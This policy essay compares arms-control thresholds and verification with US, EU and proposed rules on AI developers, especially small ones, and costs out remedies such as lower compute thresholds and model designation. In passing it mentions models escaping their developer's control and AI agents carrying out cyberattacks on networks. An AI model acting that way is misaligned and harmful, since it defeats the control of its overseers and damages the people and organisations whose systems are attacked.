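The 100-gram exemption seems to reflect a judgement that armies need tonnes and that inspecting every university chemistry department would cost too much. It can't rest on the amount being harmless, because 100 grams of a nerve agent could kill a great many people. The convention also limits each country to a total of one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes. It would take 10,000 laboratories at the 100-gram limit to reach one tonne, but a government that keeps no record of these laboratories can't be certain of its total.

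National law can be stricter than the treaty. Britain requires a licence from anyone who uses the most toxic chemicals, and the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025* describes duties on universities and individuals as well as companies. Officials contact about 350 organisations a year, so the UK government may have records of a British laboratory that is not reported to the OPCW.

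### How many states have passed the laws

Many states were slow to extend the chemical weapons ban to private individuals. By late 1998, 40 of the 119 members had told the OPCW what laws they had passed. The OPCW judged only 26 of the laws it had reviewed to be thorough enough to carry out the convention, and only 18 covered citizens abroad.

By July 2025, 130 of the OPCW's 193 members had laws covering all the basic measures, which include definitions, prohibitions and penalties, according to its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). OPCW (2026) raised the count to 131 and still called the shortfall "a significant global legal gap". Another 36 have partial laws, and 26 have none or haven't reported any. These figures come from the states themselves and don't show whether anyone enforces the laws.

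The Syrian government committed the best-documented breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention. OPCW investigators have issued four reports blaming Syria's armed forces for chemical attacks and one blaming Islamic State. Their mandate covered only Syria, so these counts don't show how often private groups elsewhere have attempted such attacks. But Syria, a large holder of chemical weapons, also sent the OPCW an inaccurate and incomplete declaration.

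### The nuclear exemption that went too far

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Many of these states have almost none, so in 1974 the agency wrote a standard Small Quantities Protocol for them. It suspended most of the detailed checks as long as a state had little material and none of it in a nuclear facility.

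The limit for plutonium is one kilogram, about an eighth of what the IAEA assumes a bomb might need. For natural uranium it is ten tonnes, roughly the amount from which the IAEA assumes a state could extract enough material for a bomb.

The protocol left the ban alone. A state that had one was as firmly bound not to build a nuclear weapon as any other, and escaped only the reports and inspections. The IAEA's governing board still concluded in 2005 that the protocol was a weakness in the system, for several reasons:

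- A state could hold small amounts of material without telling the agency, as IAEA (2005) explained when it announced the reform.
- The protocol was too easy to get and suspended too much, in the summary by VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna. A state could qualify while it was building a reactor, as long as no nuclear material had arrived.
- The agency had no independent way to confirm that a state qualified, or went on qualifying.

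The IAEA's board kept the small quantities protocol but tightened its terms. Under the IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006), a state that has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one can't use the protocol. A state that does use it must send the agency an initial report on all its nuclear material and notify the agency as soon as it decides to build a facility. Inspectors also regained the right to visit. States under the protocol are still exempt from most routine safeguards, but the agency can now check whether they qualify.

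The 2005 decision didn't change the protocols already in force in 76 states, because each state had to agree to the new text. IAEA (2020) reported that its director general was still writing to 31 states to ask them to switch or give the protocol up. In 2024, the agency could reach a conclusion about nuclear activities in 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It couldn't do so for the other 15, which all had the old protocol, though they may well have nothing to hide.

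American AI laws treat developers they don't cover much as the old protocol treated small states. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations doesn't have to report this to California or show how it calculated the figure. If its count is wrong, nobody is likely to find out. The EU's rules look more like the revised protocol, since developers must give notice when a model will cross the threshold.

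### A limit that permits everything below it

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974, bans only nuclear tests above a certain size. According to PNND's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a summary from a network of parliamentarians, each side undertakes to prohibit, prevent and not carry out underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Smaller tests remained legal, though the two governments promised to keep the number of tests to a minimum and to continue negotiating an end to all of them.

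A companion treaty in 1976 put the same limit on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, to stop either side from relabelling a weapon test as peaceful.

The long quarrel that followed was about measurement. Each country had to estimate the other's explosions from distant seismic readings, using a relation of this form:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

The constant *a* depends on the rock at the test site. Suppose *b* is 0.75, a typical value, and *a* is 0.3 higher at the Soviet site than American analysts assume. They will overestimate every Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal 100-kiloton test will look like an illegal 250-kiloton test.

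The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) treated Soviet violations as a fact. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed such accusations to a failure to allow for differences between the two countries' geology. *Test ban compliance*, an article in the journal *Science*, judged remote seismic readings too inaccurate to verify the treaty's limit on yields. American officials favoured CORRTEX, which tracks the shock wave through a cable buried near the bomb. In 1988 the research office of the US Congress, OTA, was still examining whether the treaty could be verified.

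*Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, an encyclopedia article, describes an understanding between the two governments that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them. This didn't prevent the accusations, because neither side could tell from abroad whether a small breach was deliberate.

Joint experiments, in which each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, ended the deadlock, and both countries ratified the treaty in December 1990. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the verification rules provide for seismic monitoring of every test planned above 50 kilotons, a third of the limit. This low threshold makes it much harder to exceed the limit undetected.

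If a promise to train nothing above 10^27 operations without notice were backed by a law requiring reports starting at 10^26, there would be the same useful gap between the two thresholds, though outsiders would still have trouble measuring training compute.

### A duty to legislate

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. The resolution binds every UN member, including those that never joined the weapons treaties. States may not support private groups or individuals who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must also pass and enforce laws that prohibit private parties from making, acquiring, possessing or using these weapons, and control the materials through secure storage, border checks and export rules.

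Resolution 1540 has no exemption for small organisations or small amounts. A state breaches it by failing to pass or enforce the laws it requires, even if nobody on its territory has ever tried to build a weapon. A state that has good laws and enforces them doesn't breach it just because a terrorist succeeds anyway. Of the four kinds of promise a government can make to its rivals, this is closest to a promise of reasonable measures, except that the resolution specifies the main measure.

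The wording of an AI treaty would affect whether governments could exempt small developers. A general promise to take reasonable measures would leave room for an exemption. But if a government had promised to outlaw a certain act for everyone, a law that let small developers commit that act would break the promise.

### Exempt from reporting or exempt from the ban

A government can exempt small actors from reporting and still make a credible promise about them, provided that the ban covers them and somebody can check that they are small. The chemical weapons regime roughly meets both conditions in countries that have passed the laws to implement it. The old Small Quantities Protocol met only the first condition. The test ban deliberately excluded small explosions, and nobody took it as a promise about them.

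The American state laws exempt developers below their thresholds from reporting, but they contain no underlying ban that applies to those developers or anyone else. Laws against hacking don't fill this gap well, because prosecutors would usually have to show that the developer meant to help the hacker, which is hard if it published the model for everybody. A startup below the threshold is therefore in a different position from a chemist with 50 grams of nerve agent, who files nothing with the OPCW but can go to prison for misusing it.

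The EU can in effect ban a particular small developer's model by designating it and having it withdrawn, but until then the Act's rules for general-purpose models don't forbid its release.

A ban without reporting requirements still needs a way to catch violators. For chemicals, much of that work falls to suppliers. The OPCW has been drafting "Know Your Customer" guidelines, designed with small and medium-sized companies in mind, to help sellers avoid supplying toxic chemicals, or ingredients for explosives and drugs, to people with illicit purposes. This leaves the checks to a limited number of sellers and barely affects the many honest small users. Companies that rent out computing power could do similar checks for AI, at least for the largest training runs.

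### Where the comparison fails

Chemicals and nuclear materials have weight, and inspectors can do arithmetic with it. In nuclear accounting the basic sum is:

missing material = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If someone steals eight kilograms of plutonium, the facility's material accounts should come up about eight kilograms short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place and creates no shortfall. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights total 2.8 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive.

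Weighing is imperfect for physical things too. In January 2026, OPCW inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons and found them gone. Syrian officials then reported that someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier, supposedly to a scrapyard that destroyed them. Still, the inspectors were looking for a known number of objects, each of which could be in only one place.

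A small developer can cause large-scale harm because its model can be copied. A laboratory that makes 99 grams of a nerve agent can do terrible damage, but the quantity limits how much. A small developer that publishes a dangerous model supplies everyone who downloads it, and they can pass it on. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals only between member states, normally with 30 days' notice, and forbids sending them on to a third country. A developer that offers a model for public download can't give notice of each transfer because it doesn't know in advance who the recipients will be.

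A country could reasonably sign a total ban on nuclear tests, though the ban would miss some very small explosions, if explosions that small gave a cheat little advantage. This is one of the better arguments for treaties that can't detect every breach, but it is weaker for open-weight models, because a breach that nobody notices in time may be as harmful as any other.

An AI ban would also be harder to define. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their purpose, and nerve agents have so few peaceful uses that their purpose is seldom in doubt. A model that can attack a network can also help defend one, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM-5.2 in July 2026. A law against building models for use as weapons would be easy to write, but it would not cover the case that worries governments most, a developer with no bad intentions that releases something dangerous.

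A ban on releasing models above some level of ability would reach that developer only if it knew what its model could do. A chemist who makes sarin knows what it is, but a startup may not learn that its model can break into a network until someone tests it, and proper tests take money and staff time. Extending a ban to every developer would therefore mean asking at least some small ones to test before release, which brings back part of the burden the exemptions were meant to remove.

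## What has been proposed to cover smaller developers, and what would it cost?

Few 2026 proposals would clearly bring small developers under frontier AI rules, and one federal draft would have exempted more of them than the states do. A bill that Anthropic drafted would instead lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. California's governor has published recommendations for baseline standards for "all AI developers", though "all" may not include small ones. A company that can pay for a training run of 10^25 FLOP could probably meet strict duties for about 5% of the run's computing cost. The same duties would be a heavy burden for a university laboratory, so some proposals put most of the work on regulators or on the firms that rent out chips.

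### The bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft kept the states' threshold of 10^26 operations, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it also kept the $500 million revenue test for large frontier developers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft added a lower revenue test, under which a company had to have more than $50 million in gross revenue to count as a frontier developer at all.

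A company with $2 billion from investors, no sales and a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations would therefore have had no duties under the draft's frontier rules. It would probably have been freed from its state duties too, because the draft barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expected this clause to most affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

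For developers above $50 million, the draft was stricter than the state laws in two ways. It would have required them to report some critical safety incidents that harmed nobody, whereas under SB 53 a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. It would also have required large frontier developers to be audited by a licensed outside organisation every six months, twice as often as in Illinois.

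In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The threshold was again 10^26 operations, but *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) notes that officials could have adjusted it by rule as the technology changed. A later administration could have lowered the threshold to cover smaller developers without another vote in Congress. The sponsors don't seem to have intended this. In *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026), one of them, Representative Scott Franklin, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and praised the bill for concentrating on a handful of companies.

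House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte's formal support. Two stronger proposals followed in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democratic representatives and one Republican.

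*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

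A power to block a release would fill the largest gap in the state laws, which do not prohibit publishing a dangerous model. Whether it would work against a startup depends on which models the bills cover, and Hashim and colleagues give no compute or revenue threshold for any of the three bills. Schiff's announcement, which Targeted News Service carried on 3 December, describes the target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", which poorly describes the work of a small developer well behind the leaders.

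The SAFE AI Act might also reach small developers through its liability rule, which would hold developers liable for harm their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. Liability costs a careful startup little until something goes wrong, but it deters a poor company less than a rich one. A startup with $5 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so it has less reason to care whether an accident causes $5 million of damage or much more. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would want to see test results before setting a price.

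None of these bills will pass in its current form this year. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the next one, which Democrats will control. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law then, most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

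### Anthropic's draft and the 10^25 threshold

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and described it as a version of the policy framework the company had promoted since June. Quartz (2026) gives that framework's compute threshold as 10^25 operations, the same as the EU's.

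David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He later argued, on 30 November, that smaller firms and independent developers would pay for rules meant for far more advanced systems, and that rich laboratories could absorb the cost more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The leading models take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

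A threshold of 10^25 is closer to the size of the largest companies' flagship models than the comparison with 10^27 suggests. The largest run with a public estimate, Grok 4's, used about half of 10^27, and Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5 is only 6.6 × 10^25. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 wasn't a frontier model under SB 53, and OpenAI didn't have to include it in its safety framework. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore extend coverage to some of the largest companies' flagship models as well as to startups.

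It also would not cover most of Silicon Valley today, because a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $25 million at the midpoint prices and most startups build on other companies' models. The midpoint of The Future Society's compliance estimates for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP is about €1.1 million, roughly 5% of that computing cost.

Sacks is on firmer ground with the word "eventually". Suppose the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. After five years, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost:

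$25 million × 0.7⁵ ≈ $4.2 million

Many ordinary companies could afford that, and compliance would then cost about a quarter as much as the computing. A regulator with the power to raise the threshold could prevent this. The objection would also be much weaker if the bill had a revenue test like the states', because a startup above 10^25 might then owe only a short report.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered Sacks on the threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company wrote the draft for a few congressional offices and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the statement and thinks it misses the main problem. Anthropic has promised changes, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*,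 attributes them to pressure from safety advocates, who complained that the bill was too weak.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also override some state laws.

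That test would be especially hard to meet for a small developer's model. Kimi K3 can break into small, weakly defended company networks, but it would be hard to show in advance that a particular release would cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's bill would therefore seldom let the government act against developers between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. It would give the government more information about them, because outside evaluators would have to examine covered developers and report an imminent danger within 72 hours.

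### California's standards for "all AI developers"

Governor Newsom released recommendations on 18 November 2026, two months after ordering a review of the state's AI safety laws. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the order followed cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. Under the recommendations, the state would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, let officials shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and cap the use of AI to design its successors.

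*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) promises "baseline standards for all AI developers" in its heading. Taken literally, that would end the exemption for small developers in California, where many of them work. The sentence explaining the heading is more ambiguous, saying that the state, "not companies themselves", should set standards that all AI companies must follow. This could mean that companies would no longer be able to write their own standards, as they can under SB 53, rather than that the law would cover every startup and laboratory. The announcement also describes the oversight as being for "powerful AI models", and Johnson's account of the shutdown power uses OpenAI and Anthropic as examples.

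A university laboratory that trains a model with 10^24 FLOP spends about $2.5 million on computing at the midpoint prices. Doing everything in The Future Society's estimate would cost another €824,000, increasing its spending by about a third. A baseline of a short notice and a duty to report accidents would cost the laboratory very little. California could therefore cover all developers cheaply, but not if it also required the independent testing that the recommendations ask for.

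Newsom leaves office in January, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). The first yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due on 1 January 2027, so legislators should have official advice on the thresholds at about the same time.

### A treaty with a much lower line

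The lowest proposed thresholds come from people who want to halt the development of more powerful AI. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, published a draft international agreement for the United States and China to lead. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the American threshold, and any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. To find smaller runs, governments would track AI chips and monitor every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

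The cluster limit and the training limit fit together. Sixteen such chips, each performing about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second, could do the following in a year at full speed:

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

Someone with one unmonitored cluster would need at least two years to reach the prohibited level, or about eight years at a more realistic 25% of full speed. A group that linked eight hidden clusters, with 128 chips in total, could reach it in one year.

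Some runs would escape notice under this design, but the limits are meant to keep them too small to matter. How long they would stay too small depends on how quickly training methods improve. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the computing needed for the same result falls threefold a year, a developer could match it with less than 10^24 FLOP after about a year and a half. The institute's draft would therefore also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The institute concedes that better development methods could weaken the agreement and that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

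The burden on academics would be far heavier than under any of the American bills. A university could not train a model slightly above 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $2.5 million. Belfield's proposal would spare the university because it would restrict only companies that want very large numbers of advanced chips, but it would also miss a startup able to replicate Kimi K2.5.

### Four remedies compared

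A government that wants to cover more small developers without a treaty has four main options, which it could combine. The costs below use the midpoint prices for rented chips.

| Remedy | Who is newly covered | Cost to startups and academics | Could a foreign government check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold of 10^25 | Developers that spend about $25 million or more on a run | About 5% of the computing cost; nothing for most universities | Partly |
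| Power to designate a model | Only developers whose models regulators choose | Nothing before designation, then heavy duties at short notice | It could read a public list and test open-weight models itself |
| Light duties for all, heavy duties for a few | Every developer above a low floor, such as 10^23 | A few thousand dollars per model | It could read the law, but not see who failed to file |
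| Reports from computing providers | No developer directly; providers report large customers | Very little, apart from some privacy | Hardly at all |

### Lowering the threshold

A lower threshold is the simplest change, and it leaves developers in little doubt about whether the law applies to them. But a line at 10^25 would still miss Kimi K2.5, and an American startup that matched it. A line at 5 × 10^24 would cover that model today but not for long. With a threefold gain in efficiency each year, the same result would need only this much three years later:

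5.8 × 10^24 ÷ 3³ ≈ 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about $500,000 of computing. To cover such models, legislators would have to lower the threshold until it included many university groups, for whom the full duties could cost more than the training run. The Center for Data Innovation calls this kind of over-inclusion a compliance tax. No plausible compute threshold would cover capable models made without a large training run. The Center lists ways to make them, such as pruning, which removes the less useful parts of an existing model, and quantization, which stores its weights less precisely.

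Lower lines are also harder to check from abroad, since a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP draws only about 7 megawatts.

### Designating individual models

The EU can already designate models, but it does so by comparing them with the most advanced ones, which makes the power hard to use against small developers that trail the leaders. Congress could instead let CAISI designate any model that passes a fixed test, such as completing a simulated attack on a company network.

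Running the tests would be cheap. An attempt on the British AI Security Institute's simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Epoch AI knew of 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025. Ten attempts with each of them, at the same price, would cost:

324 × 10 × $46 ≈ $150,000

Staff would cost much more than computing, but many of these models are too weak to need ten attempts, and a small team could screen the open-weight ones. To screen closed models, the team would need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

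Designation costs most startups and academics nothing, but it is unpredictable for the few it affects. A company that had not budgeted for compliance might need a safety framework and an audit, perhaps after customers had begun to rely on its model. Companies could plan better if regulators published the tests and pass marks in advance.

The main weakness of designation is timing, because a regulator can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. It would have to test the model before release, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, and it can do that only if it knows the model is coming. A foreign government could judge the results more easily than usual, though, because it could download an open-weight model and run similar tests. It could then ask why the regulator had not designated the model.

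### Light duties for everyone

SB 53 already places light duties on frontier developers with lower revenue. A legislature could extend those duties to every developer above a floor such as 10^23 FLOP, the EU's guide figure for general-purpose models, and require frameworks and audits only from large companies. The law would need to exclude businesses that only customise someone else's model, or supermarkets with a shopping assistant would also have to file reports.

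The cost depends on the duties. If a notice took 20 hours to prepare, it would cost about $2,000 at $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in the Californian estimates. Eighty hours of basic testing at the same rate would add about $8,000. The total would be 0.4% of the computing cost of a 10^24 FLOP training run and about 4% at 10^23. A doctoral student could probably do the work, but it would be a noticeable burden for a laboratory that released a new model every month.

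Incident reports alone would achieve little for open-weight models, because developers seldom learn what people do with the copies they download. It would be more useful to require a short notice before release, listing the model's training compute and its results on one or two standard tests of dangerous abilities. Developers would have to test their models before publishing them, and regulators could look more closely at the few with worrying scores.

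This remedy also makes it easiest for a rival country to check whether the law covers everyone, since anyone can read the statute. Compliance would be much harder to check. From abroad, a developer that never files looks the same as one that doesn't exist, and a government might keep the test results secret to avoid revealing which models are good at hacking.

### Reports from computing providers

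Companies that rent out chips could report unusually large customers to the government, much as sellers of dangerous chemicals watch for suspicious buyers. Startups and academics would have almost nothing to do, and providers already keep the necessary records for billing. Customers would lose some privacy, and smaller providers would bear a cost that the largest cloud companies would hardly notice.

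President Biden's 2023 order contained a version of this for foreign customers, but its minimum cluster size of 10^20 operations per second would have missed most large runs. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 52,000 chips of the H800 type, and their combined peak speed is only about half that:

52,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 5.1 × 10^19 operations per second

A developer could have avoided the rule by using a smaller cluster for longer. Counting chip-hours would prevent this. If providers reported every customer that used more than a million chip-hours in three months, they would flag runs of about 9 × 10^23 FLOP or more. Kimi K2.5's run took roughly 6.5 million chip-hours, so a startup doing a similar run would have to split it across seven providers to avoid being reported, which would make training slower and more expensive.

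But providers can't always tell what a customer is doing. A company that runs 460 chips continuously to answer its users' questions also uses a million chip-hours in three months, so regulators would receive many reports that had nothing to do with training. Developers with their own chips would need a separate duty to report.

A foreign government would see almost none of this, because rental contracts are confidential. It would have to trust the other side's regulator or negotiate access to the reports. Still, provider reports would reveal when an unfamiliar developer is training a large model, which a power to designate models would not. They would not help with a distilled model that took 10^23 FLOP, or about 112,000 chip-hours. A government would learn that such a model was dangerous only from a notice by its developer or a test after release.
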